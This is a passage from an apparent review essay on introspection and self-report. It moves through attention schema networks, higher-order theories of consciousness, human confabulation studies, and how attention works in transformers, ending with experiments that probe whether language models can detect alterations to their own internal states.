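Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks color an image together, with a shared reward for coloring new pixels and a penalty for coloring the same pixel at the same time. Average rewards were 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did, and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the schema network colored few pixels while its partner colored more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner had learned to predict the schema network. But because the schema network colored so few pixels, its partner could easily have avoided overlaps without predicting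 it.

In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a more recent paper on cooperation, each agent receives its partner's previous attention map as an input, so it has less need to model where its partner is attending. Training also encourages both agents to focus on objects relevant to the task.

### Networks that predict themselves

Why might a self-model make a network easier to read? Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, a study that Graziano co-authored, proposed that learning to predict oneself means becoming more predictable. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews while also predicting some of their own activations. Training minimised

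*L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n)(â − a)²,*

where *L_c* is the classification error, *a* is the list of *n* actual activations, *â* is the network's prediction of them, and *w_c* and *w_s* set the importance of the two tasks. Training can reduce the second term by improving the predictions *â*, but it can also change the activations *a* so that they are easier to predict.

The networks did become simpler. The parameters in the output layer were less spread out, and the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses, fell. It generally fell further when self-prediction counted for more in training. Accuracy stayed about the same or dropped slightly on digits and photographs, and rose slightly on film reviews. When self-prediction counted for too much, the smallest digit networks failed to learn the digits.

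In the digit networks, the output layer received the same activations that it had to predict, so in principle it could have copied them. Premakumar and colleagues therefore have good evidence about what self-prediction does to a network, but less evidence that their networks built anything like an attention schema. Their result also matters for self-reports, because training a system to describe its own states may make its descriptions more accurate partly by changing those states.

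The system in Tomaszewski's *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) learned about itself differently, by disturbing its own components, alone and in pairs. It learned to predict the effects of disturbing pairs it had not tried. Increasing the number of pairs it tried from 4 to 56 cut the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In a separate test, shuffling the record of which disturbance had caused which effect raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the predictions depended on facts about the network. Using these predictions to choose changes to the network worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than a simpler method that relied directly on remembered results.

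### From control to speech

Researchers can now build a self-model of attention, measure what it contains and switch it off. But none of these agents describes its attention in words. Wilterson and Graziano imagine asking their agent what is present besides the ball and the paddle. They suggest that if someone extracted the agent's information and put it into words, the answer would describe another moving thing, without which the ball is effectively invisible. They wrote this description themselves, and the agent has no component that could produce it.

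The designers also supplied most of each schema. Wilterson and Graziano supplied the second grid, Piefke and colleagues supplied the square, and Liu and colleagues specified both what the recurrent network should predict and how it could control attention. These studies therefore don't show whether a network trained for another purpose, such as predicting text, would develop a schema without such help.

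A network that develops an attention schema might still not use it when reporting. In *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, Thorat and Chopra (2026) cite the movable-square study, which Thorat co-authored, as evidence on whether a schema helps control attention. They argue that the theory's further claim, that reports draw on the same schema, needs separate evidence.

A ball-catching agent that could talk would be a good place to look for it. The agent might report its spotlight's position by consulting the schema, but it could also find the clean patch in the noisy view, or say where the ball is and assume the spotlight is there too. The kind of test Normandale and colleagues propose would be simple here, because an experimenter could move the black square in Wilterson and Graziano's second grid while leaving the spotlight where it was. If the agent then steered wrongly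 but still reported the spotlight's position correctly, the report would be coming from somewhere other than the schema.

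## Higher-order representations and the errors in human self-report

People, unlike the ball-catching agents, can describe what is going on in their minds, and psychologists have spent decades checking these descriptions against behavior. Higher-order theories propose that the descriptions express the brain's representations of its own mental states, and that these representations can be wrong.

### Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts

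The philosopher David Rosenthal starts from the common-sense point that nobody would call a pain conscious if the person in pain was wholly unaware of it. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, call this the transitivity principle. In its full version, a state is conscious only if the person is aware of it as their own and that awareness seems direct. A man who learns from a friend that he is jealous is aware of his jealousy, but his awareness does not seem direct, because he knows it came from what the friend told him.

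This awareness need not be direct, though. Rosenthal's *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance* (2018) allows that inference may help produce it, as long as the person never notices the inference. So if a human translator feels certain of having concentrated on the word "bank", that feeling is poor evidence that the translator didn't infer it.

Rosenthal explains our awareness of our own mental states as a thought about them. When someone sees a red apple, their visual system contains a first-order representation of red, and a separate, higher-order thought represents that "I am seeing red". The higher-order thought is usually unconscious, since being aware of it would take a further thought about it. Some earlier theorists proposed an inner sense instead. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that there is no organ for such a sense, and that inner awareness has no colors or smells of its own, which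 makes it more like thinking than perceiving.

A person who says "I see red" is putting the higher-order thought into words, so the report can be no better than the thought. Weisberg and Rosenthal distinguish three cases:

| Case | What the visual system is doing | Higher-order thought | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | representing red | "I am seeing red" | "I see red" |
| Inaccurate | representing green | "I am seeing red" | "I see red" |
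| Empty | nothing relevant | "I am seeing red" | "I see red" |

According to the theory, all three are the same for the person. Someone who doubts their eyes can touch the apple, but they have no second sense for checking a higher-order thought.

Rosenthal thinks such errors actually happen. Some dental patients report feeling pain during drilling even though an anaesthetic or a missing nerve makes pain impossible. The usual explanation is that they mistake vibration and fear for pain. Once they learn this, they experience the next drilling as vibration and fear, but still remember the earlier one as painful.

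The dental case also suggests that a report can be true without being grounded, which the table leaves out. This would happen if the anaesthetic had failed and the patient was in pain, but fear and vibration alone produced the thought "I am in pain".

### Block's objection and the replies

The philosopher Ned Block, in *The higher order approach to consciousness is defunct* (2011), argues that a version of the objection from mismatches is fatal to the theory. His argument runs roughly as follows:

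1. A conscious state is a state that the person is aware of being in.
2. In the empty case, the theory implies that the person has an experience just like seeing red. The person must therefore be in some conscious state.
3. That state cannot be the visual state of seeing red, because no such state exists.
4. It cannot be the higher-order thought either, because the person is unaware of having it.

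The theory thus implies that the person both is and is not in a conscious state.

One reply rejects the third step. Weisberg and Rosenthal argue that a person can be aware of a mental state that does not exist, just as Macbeth is in some sense aware of a dagger that does not exist. For them, a state is conscious if it appears to the person in the right way, whether or not it is there. Block considers this an abuse of the idea of what an experience is like. Weisberg (2011) admits to abusing Block's notion of it, but argues that a theory of consciousness needs his own notion instead.

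Richard Brown instead rejects the first step and holds that the higher-order state is itself the conscious one, even though the person is unaware of it. This avoids non-existent conscious states, but Weisberg and Rosenthal point out that on Brown's view there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. Other philosophers deny that empty cases can occur, perhaps because a higher-order thought needs feedback from its target to form. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that ruling out empty cases would not settle what explains the experience in ordinary ones.

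In *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, Brown, Lau and LeDoux (2019) derive a prediction from the objection about mismatched content. If higher-order theories are right, experimenters should find cases where people's experience changes while the first-order representation stays the same. They add that the objection arises only if the higher-order state describes the first-order content again, which some versions of the theory deny.

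Lau and Brown's *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?* describes possible empty cases. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have vivid hallucinations of faces and patterns. These would be empty cases if seeing requires that region, which is disputed. In an experiment by Rahnev and colleagues, people looked for faint striped patches. The experimenters gave the patches more contrast where people were not attending, so that people could detect them equally well at attended and unattended places. People still said "yes, I saw it" more often at the unattended places, whether or not a patch was there.

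Lau and Brown interpret this as an experience that exceeds the visual signal behind it. Block's side can answer that people were just more willing to say yes. Brown and colleagues reply that the effect persisted after extensive training with feedback, which should have removed a mere habit of answering. This supports their interpretation, but people can also persist in a poor strategy after feedback. The result still shows that people can report seeing something more often without becoming better at seeing it.

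### From the world, from within, or noise

Rosenthal's theory does not specify how the brain would produce a higher-order state. Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory does, starting from a practical problem. Neurons that normally respond to faces also fire at random, when a person remembers a face, and when a person expects one. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, explains how a mechanism called the discriminator could sort these signals:

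1. It receives a signal from the visual system, for example one that stands for a red dot.
2. It compares the signal with the usual level of noise and uses other cues, such as whether the signal changes with the person's intentions.
3. It classifies the signal as coming from the world, as internally generated, or as noise.
4. It passes on the classification together with a pointer, which works like a shelf number in a library. The pointer says where to find the representation of the red dot without copying it.

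If the discriminator classifies the signal as coming from the world, the person becomes aware of seeing a red dot and is strongly inclined to believe that one is there. The discriminator does not describe the dot, so it cannot describe a red dot as green. Its characteristic errors are about where the signal came from. In a classic experiment by Perky, which Gershman discusses in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, people described objects they were imagining while the experimenter projected dim pictures of those objects in front of them. They mistook the pictures for their own mental images.

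Later work also found the opposite error. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming had people imagine a striped pattern while watching flickering noise, and on the final trial they made a real pattern gradually appear. Asking each person only once kept people from learning that real patterns might appear. The results suggested that the brain mixes imagined and real signals and judges the mixture real if it is strong enough, so vivid imagery can pass for perception. People seem to have little insight into individual mistakes of this kind. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) found that people showed some understanding of the problem when asked about the whole experiment, but that understanding was unrelated to how well their confidence tracked their errors from trial to trial.

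Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, concentrates on how people decide whether to say "I saw something". He proposes that the brain infers two things from its sensory data *X*: what is there (*W*, for example a left-tilted or right-tilted pattern) and whether anything is there at all (*A*, present or absent). To answer the second question, it adds up the evidence for every possible content:

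*P(A | X) ∝ P(A) Σ P(W | A) P(X | W).*

Suppose a pattern appears on half of trials and is equally likely to tilt left or right. On one trial, the sensory data would have a probability of 0.4 if the pattern tilted left, 0.1 if it tilted right, and 0.4 if there were no pattern. If there is a pattern, the chance that it tilts left is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. But the chance that there is a pattern is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.4), or 38%. The person would sincerely say "I saw nothing" but, if forced to guess the tilt, would say "left" and usually be right when there was a pattern. This resembles blindsight but requires no brain damage, because the same data can favor one tilt over the other while making it more likely that there was no pattern.

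The higher-order state in this model represents only presence or absence, while the lower levels hold the details. Beliefs about attention serve as evidence about whether something was seen, since a person who knows their eyes were shut can be sure they saw nothing. In attention schema theory, by contrast, reports of awareness describe the brain's model of attention.

These theories disagree about what the higher-order state contains, and researchers have begun to test them against each other. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *How does your brain know what's real?*, compared brain scans of people seeing and imagining objects. They identified regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex, where activity differed between seeing and imagining regardless of the object. This difference could be the dedicated reality signal that Lau's theory predicts, but it could also arise because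 real objects are more vivid than imagined ones. The researchers therefore present the regions as places to test the theories and do not yet claim to have settled which is right.

### Measuring how well people judge themselves

If people have higher-order representations of their own performance, they should know when they are likely to be right. The simplest way to test this is to have them make many difficult judgments and rate their confidence in each. Researchers then need to measure how well people do the task separately from how well they judge their own performance.

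The measure of doing the task is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). Suppose people judge whether lines lean left or right. If answering "right" counts as a hit when the line leans right and a false alarm when it leans left,

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),*

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a *d′* of 2, and someone who guesses has a *d′* of 0. A general preference for answering "right" raises both rates and leaves *d′* roughly unchanged.

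For judging one's own performance, Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recommend a measure called *meta-d′*. It starts from an ideal observer, whose confidence makes full use of the evidence behind each answer. The experimenter asks what *d′* an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the real person gave. In the simplest case, with no preference for left or right, an ideal observer with sensitivity *m* who reports high confidence whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff *c* will do so on these proportions of trials:

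*when right: Φ(m/2 − c) / Φ(m/2)*

*when wrong: Φ(−m/2 − c) / Φ(−m/2),*

where *Φ* converts standard deviations back into proportions. The experimenter fills in the two proportions observed and solves for *m*, which is meta-d′.

Here are three hypothetical observers, each of whom judges 1,000 lines and gets 840 right, so that *d′* is 2 for all of them:

| Observer | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Simple correlation | meta-d′ | meta-d′ / d′ |
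|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 499 of 840 (59%) | 23 of 160 (14%) | 0.33 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 488 of 840 (58%) | 55 of 160 (34%) | 0.17 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 308 of 840 (37%) | 6 of 160 (4%) | 0.26 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ana and Ben see the lines equally well and are confident roughly equally often, but Ben's confidence is much less informative. He is right 90% of the time when confident and 77% when not, compared with 96% and 71% for Ana. Fleming and Lau would interpret his ratio to mean that half the evidence available for his answers was lost when he judged them.

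Cleo is as good as Ana at telling her right answers from her wrong ones, but less willing to report high confidence. The simple correlation between confidence and accuracy makes her look worse because it mixes sensitivity with bias, while meta-d′ separates them. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ also corrects for task difficulty, because someone who is guessing can't tell good guesses from bad ones, however skilled they are at judging themselves.

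The ratio does not show why a score is low. Ben may be rating his confidence from a noisier copy of the evidence, or his idea of what counts as confident may change from one trial to the next.

### Good confidence without a higher-order representation

Ana's ratio of 1 looks like excellent self-knowledge, but a very simple device could achieve it. Let the device compute one number, *x*, which represents how far the line seems to lean. On average *x* is +1 for lines that lean right and −1 for lines that lean left, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The device answers "right" if *x* is positive and "left" if it is negative, and takes its confidence from the size of *x*:

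*confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|)).*

A system that judges a line from evidence *x* can compute its confidence from *x* alone. If *x* is 0.2, its confidence is 60%, and if *x* is 2, it is 98%. The system will be confident mostly when it is right, because strong evidence is usually correct, but it represents only the line. The ideal observer behind meta-d′ works this way, so a perfect meta-d′/d′ ratio is compatible with having no higher-order representation.

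Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, call this a first-order model and compare it with two others. As a task gets easier, people grow more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. All three models reproduce this pattern, so explaining it doesn't require more than a first-order model. In that model, the pattern occurs because an easy stimulus rarely produces an error, and when it does, the misleading evidence is usually weak.

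A first-order model can't rate its own answer as probably wrong. Its confidence never falls below 50%, because if its evidence had favored the other answer, it would have given that one. People, however, often know that they have pressed the wrong key almost as soon as they press it.

A system can even notice its own errors without a higher-order representation. In Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model, more evidence about the line arrives after the answer, and confidence falls if that evidence favors the other answer. In their second-order model, the decision and the confidence rating draw on separate but related samples of evidence. The system uses its confidence sample and the answer it gave to infer how well its decision process probably performed, much as it would judge somebody else's.

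Suppose the two samples have independent noise of the size above. If the confidence sample is +1.5 but the person pressed "left", the second-order model gives a 21% chance that "left" was correct. If the sample is +0.2 and the person pressed "right", the model gives an 89% chance that "right" was correct, compared with 60% from the sample alone, because the key press is evidence about what the decision process registered. People's own actions should affect their confidence only if they are making this kind of inference, which suggests a way to tell the models apart.

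A self-evaluation can thus be second-order and still be an inference. The system's advantage over an outsider is its internal sample, and the system has no advantage if that sample contains only what an outsider could also observe.

People's judgments of whether they controlled a movement depended on both its delay and how noisy their view was. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* compared a second-order model of these judgments, in which people represent their own sensory noise, with a model that did not require this. The evidence did not support the second-order model. Without the comparison, the effect of noise might have suggested that people were monitoring the quality of their own perception.

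### Reasons that were not the causes

People find it harder to explain why they did something than to rate how confident they are that they did it well, and the best-known results are discouraging. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

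In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer to a later question. For example, memorising "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across the questions, the word pairs raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Students rarely mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

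Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behavior using general beliefs about what causes what, which an outsider could apply just as well. The most direct test of this is to compare people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. In *Verbal Reports About Causal Influences on Social Judgments* (1977), Nisbett and Bellows had 128 students read a job application from a woman called Jill. The experimenters varied five facts about her, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students rated Jill in four respects and estimated how much each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed how such facts would affect someone's judgment.

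The students' accounts closely matched the outsiders' guesses, but for three of the four ratings they did not match the real effects of the facts. The exception was Jill's intelligence. Students accurately reported what had influenced that rating, but the outsiders also guessed accurately, presumably because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. The students' accuracy about that rating is therefore not evidence that they introspected.

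Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found that people explained choices they had not made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 120 people saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People detected at most 26% of the swaps, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Their explanations after undetected swaps were about as detailed, emotional and certain as their ordinary ones. One man said he had chosen the woman in the swapped photograph because he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

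The earrings cannot have caused his choice, so he confabulated that explanation. The experiment is less informative about the explanations people give when nobody has swapped the photographs. Those explanations sound the same, so they could also be confabulated, but people might instead have real access to some of their reasons and invent others only when asked to explain why they chose a photograph they had not chosen.

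### Reports about attention, search and time

Researchers can compare people's reports of where they looked or how long they took with an independent record. In *Subjective report of eye fixations during serial visual search*, Marti, Bayet and Dehaene (2015) tracked people's eyes while they searched a display, then asked them where they thought their eyes had gone. People correctly reported some of their eye movements, missed others, and reported some they had never made. Marti and colleagues suggest that these false reports may reflect shifts of attention without eye movement. If so, people were correctly reporting where their attention went but mistaking those shifts for eye movements.

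People can partly predict where someone will look from the picture alone. In *You Think You Know Where You Looked? You Better Look Again* (2016), Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe showed people scenes for three seconds and sometimes asked them to click on 12 places where they had just looked. Later, they asked the same people to click where somebody else would have looked in new scenes. People located their own fixations better than chance, but with natural scenes they did no better than when guessing about someone else. With artificial scenes, they were only slightly better at locating their own. Most of their apparent knowledge of their own gaze could have come from common sense about what attracts the eye.

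Reyes and Sackur (2014) found better evidence of access in *Introspection during visual search*. Their participants searched either for an item that stood out at once or for one identifiable only by a combination of features, and after each search estimated how many items they had scanned. People could have based their estimates on how long they had taken or how much their eyes had moved, so the experimenters controlled for both. The estimates still differed between the two kinds of search, which suggests that people can monitor some features of the search itself.

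People can be accurate about one part of a process and unaware of another. In *Limits on Introspection*, Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008) asked people to estimate their own response times after each trial. When people did one task at a time, their estimates closely followed their real response times. When they did two tasks in quick succession, the second decision had to wait for the first, because the brain cannot make both at once. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, put this delay at hundreds of milliseconds. The delay showed up in people's real response times for the second task but was entirely missing from their estimates.

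This error is hard to explain as general vagueness, since the same people could judge short times well. Corallo and colleagues suggest that people's estimates track how long their central decision process is available for the task, which excludes time spent waiting. If so, the reports are grounded in a real quantity, but not the one the experimenters asked about.

### When people are right about themselves

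In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that Nisbett and Wilson had asked the wrong questions. They held that people can accurately report the information they are attending to while they work, such as the intermediate results of a sum. When people are asked why they did something, or are asked long afterwards, they may never have attended to the information they need or may have forgotten it, so they infer an answer. On this view, the stocking experiment shows little about whether people can report the steps of a calculation as they do it. Dehaene and colleagues likewise hold that humans are capable of real introspection, but that it is largely restricted to slow, step-by-step computation.

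Thinking aloud may change the thinking it is meant to report. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task. Asking people to explain their thinking did change their performance, sometimes for the better. These results support Ericsson and Simon's distinction between voicing thoughts and explaining them, but people can still describe a process falsely even when reporting doesn't disturb it.

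Other critics question whether the experiments tested what people could have known. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, pointed out that some of the effects existed only as differences between groups. A student who read one version of Jill's application could not compare it with the others. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that position may not have directly caused the shoppers' choices. A shopper who examines the stockings from left to right, and prefers each new pair if it seems at least as good as the last, will tend to choose the rightmost pair. That shopper would be right to deny caring about position, and the experimenters did not ask about the order of inspection.

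When people make many judgments, experimenters can estimate how much weight each person gives to each piece of information. Reilly and Doherty (1989), in *A Note on the Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Research*, found that many people could recognise their own pattern of weights among other people's. General beliefs about what influences judgment would not help much, because they would apply equally to everyone's pattern.

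How people are asked also matters. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with swapped photographs, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. After these interviews, people detected 80% of the swaps. The interviews may have given them access to the process of choosing, as the researchers believe, or may just have helped them remember the chosen face better, which would be enough to notice a swap.

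### Designing a test of self-report

To test whether a state caused a report, an experimenter has to change the state without giving the person another way to know about it. Reyes and Sackur (2017) attempted this in *Introspective access to implicit shifts of attention*. Just before each search, they flashed a cue so faint that people were largely unaware of it. People's performance showed that the cue guided their attention, and the cue also changed their estimates of how complex the search had been. They could not easily have inferred those estimates from a cue they barely noticed, but they could still have noticed that the search went quickly and based their estimates on that.

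Comparing a person with an observer rules out some of these alternative routes, as long as the observer has all the information available outside the person's head. The outsiders in the study of Jill's application never read it, and still matched the students. If the students had done better, the experimenters would have needed a second group of outsiders who had read the application and seen the students' ratings. As with the ambiguous word "bank", the comparison also needs cases where an outsider cannot easily guess the answer. Singh and colleagues drew on this human literature for their requirements for introspection in language models. Later sections describe similar controls in experiments on models.

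How reports are scored matters as much as what they are compared with. People in Rahnev's experiment reported seeing more patches at unattended places, and an experimenter who never included a trial without a patch would have concluded that they saw better there. Marti and colleagues recorded every eye movement, so they could count both the movements people failed to report and those they reported but had not made.

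## What attention is in a transformer and what it leaves for a report to use

Attention weights are a language model's closest equivalent to a recording of someone's eye movements, and researchers can read them exactly. But attention in a transformer is a different thing from attention in a person, and the weights themselves never reach the part of the network that produces the report.

### The calculation

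Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and gave this formula for one attention head:

*Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.*

The head computes it in five steps:

1. It turns the residual-stream vector at each token into three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value, using matrices learned in training. *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of all the queries, keys and values, with one row per token.
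2. It scores every query against every key by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. *QKᵀ* is the table of scores. The small *ᵀ* means that the rows of *K* become columns, which lets the multiplication pair each query with each key.
3. It divides the scores by *√d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a key. Longer vectors tend to give larger scores, and very large scores make the network hard to train.
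4. It applies softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total for that query. The results are the attention weights. They are all positive and add up to 1.
5. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a model is about to write the French word for "bank", and one head gives "bank", "river" and "walked" scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. Softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the head's output consists mostly of the value from "bank". After one more multiplication, the head adds this output to the residual stream. Language models give zero weight to tokens later in the text, so information flows only forwards.

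### Many heads and no controller

In psychology and neuroscience, attention is roughly the "adaptive control of limited resources" (Sawant and Singh, 2020, *Understanding Attention*). Attending to one thing can keep people from noticing much else. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the experiment in which people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

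Like signals in the brain, the tokens in a transformer compete, since one can gain weight in a head only if others lose it. But each head assigns its weights separately, so a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, the example in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), has 1,152 sets of weights for each token it processes. One head may put most of its weight on "bank" while another puts it on "river", and a word to which one head gives little or no weight can still affect the output through another. Many heads also give a large share of their weight to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. The report "I focused on the word 'bank'" would therefore have to summarise more than a thousand sets of weights, many of which differ.

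Vaswani and colleagues' design also has no component dedicated to directing attention. The attention weights depend on how well queries match keys, and both are computed from the contents of the residual stream. A network could learn to steer its own attention by writing suitable information there, but the design doesn't require it to.

### Different weights, same output

A head passes on the weighted sum of the values and discards the weights. Take three tokens with the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5):

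| Weights on the three tokens | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0, 0, 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the first row the head ignores the third token, and in the second it ignores everything else. A later layer that received only the output could not tell which had happened, so no report based on that output alone could either. (Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but the third row shows that the problem doesn't depend on zeros.)

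The attention patterns in the two rows give the same output for this text, but they depend on different tokens. If someone replaced the third token with one whose value was (0, 0) and kept the weights the same, the first row's output would not change, but the second row's would become (0, 0).

The example relies on the third value lying exactly halfway between the other two, but longer texts need no such coincidence. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that if a head reads *n* tokens and each value has *m* numbers, there are at least *n − m − 1* independent ways to change its attention weights without changing its output. For a head with 64-number values, that is at least 63 ways with 128 tokens and 935 with 1,000.

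*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) emphasises that a head's output does determine its attention weights when a text is short enough to have no more tokens than a value vector has numbers. The sentence about the bank is well within that limit for most heads. But recovering the weights from the output also requires knowing the value vectors, and the head adds its output to a vector that already contains the results of other heads and layers.

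Brunner and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. When they applied it to BERT, an early transformer, a large peak of attention to the markers between sentences disappeared from the middle layers, so those large weights had not affected the output.

### Whether attention weights explain outputs

A dispute in 2019 centred on the possibility that different attention weights could give the same result. Researchers often presented the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a model's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly on recurrent networks with a single attention layer. One network gave a large weight to the word "waste" when it judged a film review to be negative. Jain and Wallace found that very different weights, favouring the word "was", left the prediction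 essentially unchanged. Across film reviews, the weights also correlated only weakly with the effects of removing words, at about 0.3, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words identically.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to produce different weights but the same predictions, the resulting weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then used the weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights had captured something about which words mattered. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation,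 even if it isn't the only one. They also accepted Jain and Wallace's evidence that the weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance.

Researchers now mostly ask which heads matter for a particular output, and check by intervening. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, removed random parts of texts, measured how much this changed a model's answers, and used the results to learn a coefficient *θ* for each head. They then estimated the influence of any passage as

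*influence = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … ,*

where *a₁* is the attention that the first head gives the passage, and so on through all the heads. This predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that require many removals for every new answer. A plain average over heads was often quite inaccurate. When one model answered a question about the length of a field goal, for example, one head attended to the three distances in the article while two others attended to seemingly unrelated passages.

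Changing average attention can also have little effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased small language models' attention to words like "of" and to punctuation by 16–24%. Two of the models got no better at retrieving information from context, a third may have got worse, and the effects in a fourth roughly cancelled out. However, they confirmed the increase only over short distances, and some of the null results are for longer ones. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model followed an instruction not to use a word with cases where it used the word anyway. The average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model followed the instruction and 0.011 when it didn't.

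In deeper layers, the vector at a token contains information from other tokens too, so a head attending to "river" may be collecting information about "bank". According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), tracing attention through all the layers matches the effects of removing words better than the raw weights do.

A high average attention weight on "bank" is weak evidence for a model's report that it focused on "bank" while translating a sentence. A better check is whether changing or removing "bank" alters the translation more than doing the same to other words.

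### How traces of attention reach later words

The attention weights are gone once a head has finished, but the information it fetched remains and can affect later processing. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". At the first "Sally", some heads attended to the "Aunt" before it and left information that meant roughly "the previous token was Aunt". At the second "Aunt", heads in later layers used this kind of information to find the right name. When the researchers kept these heads from matching on the information that Sally was an aunt's name, the model predicted generic names for aunts.

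A later layer could infer from such a trace that some head had attended to "Aunt". But the trace itself is a first-order representation, because it represents a fact about the text and not the fact that attention took place.

Several heads may also attend to the same word and fetch different information about it, so their outputs together may distinguish attention patterns that one head's output cannot. A later head could also repeat an earlier comparison, since much of the information behind the original queries and keys is still in the residual stream. The result would be a reconstruction of the earlier attention and might be wrong.

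Earlier processing affects a report many words later mainly through stored keys and values. Programs usually keep these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Kulveit used the cache to separate a past state from a present one. He added a concept vector only while the network processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking whether there had been an injection. The text was fixed in advance and held no clue, so the rise in correct detections had to depend on the stored keys and values. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues about the same work, describes the cache as a persistent hidden state within a conversation.

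*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* identified heads that can turn such a trace into an answer. Researchers altered one of ten labelled tokens inside three small models and asked which it was, or whether there had been no change. The models located the alteration on 44–66% of trials, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. Two groups of heads did much of the work:

- One or two "router" heads in a later layer attended to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected these heads to a different candidate, that candidate became the most common answer, though less reliably in one of the models.
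- A group of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any change. When the researchers replaced their outputs with those from an undisturbed run, the model answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still supplied a location.

A trace can also be present in a model without showing up in its answer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside networks with random parameters. A linear probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, compared with about 11% for guessing. So attention spreads traces of a disturbance to later tokens even in an untrained network. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, a probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers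 were still no better than guessing.

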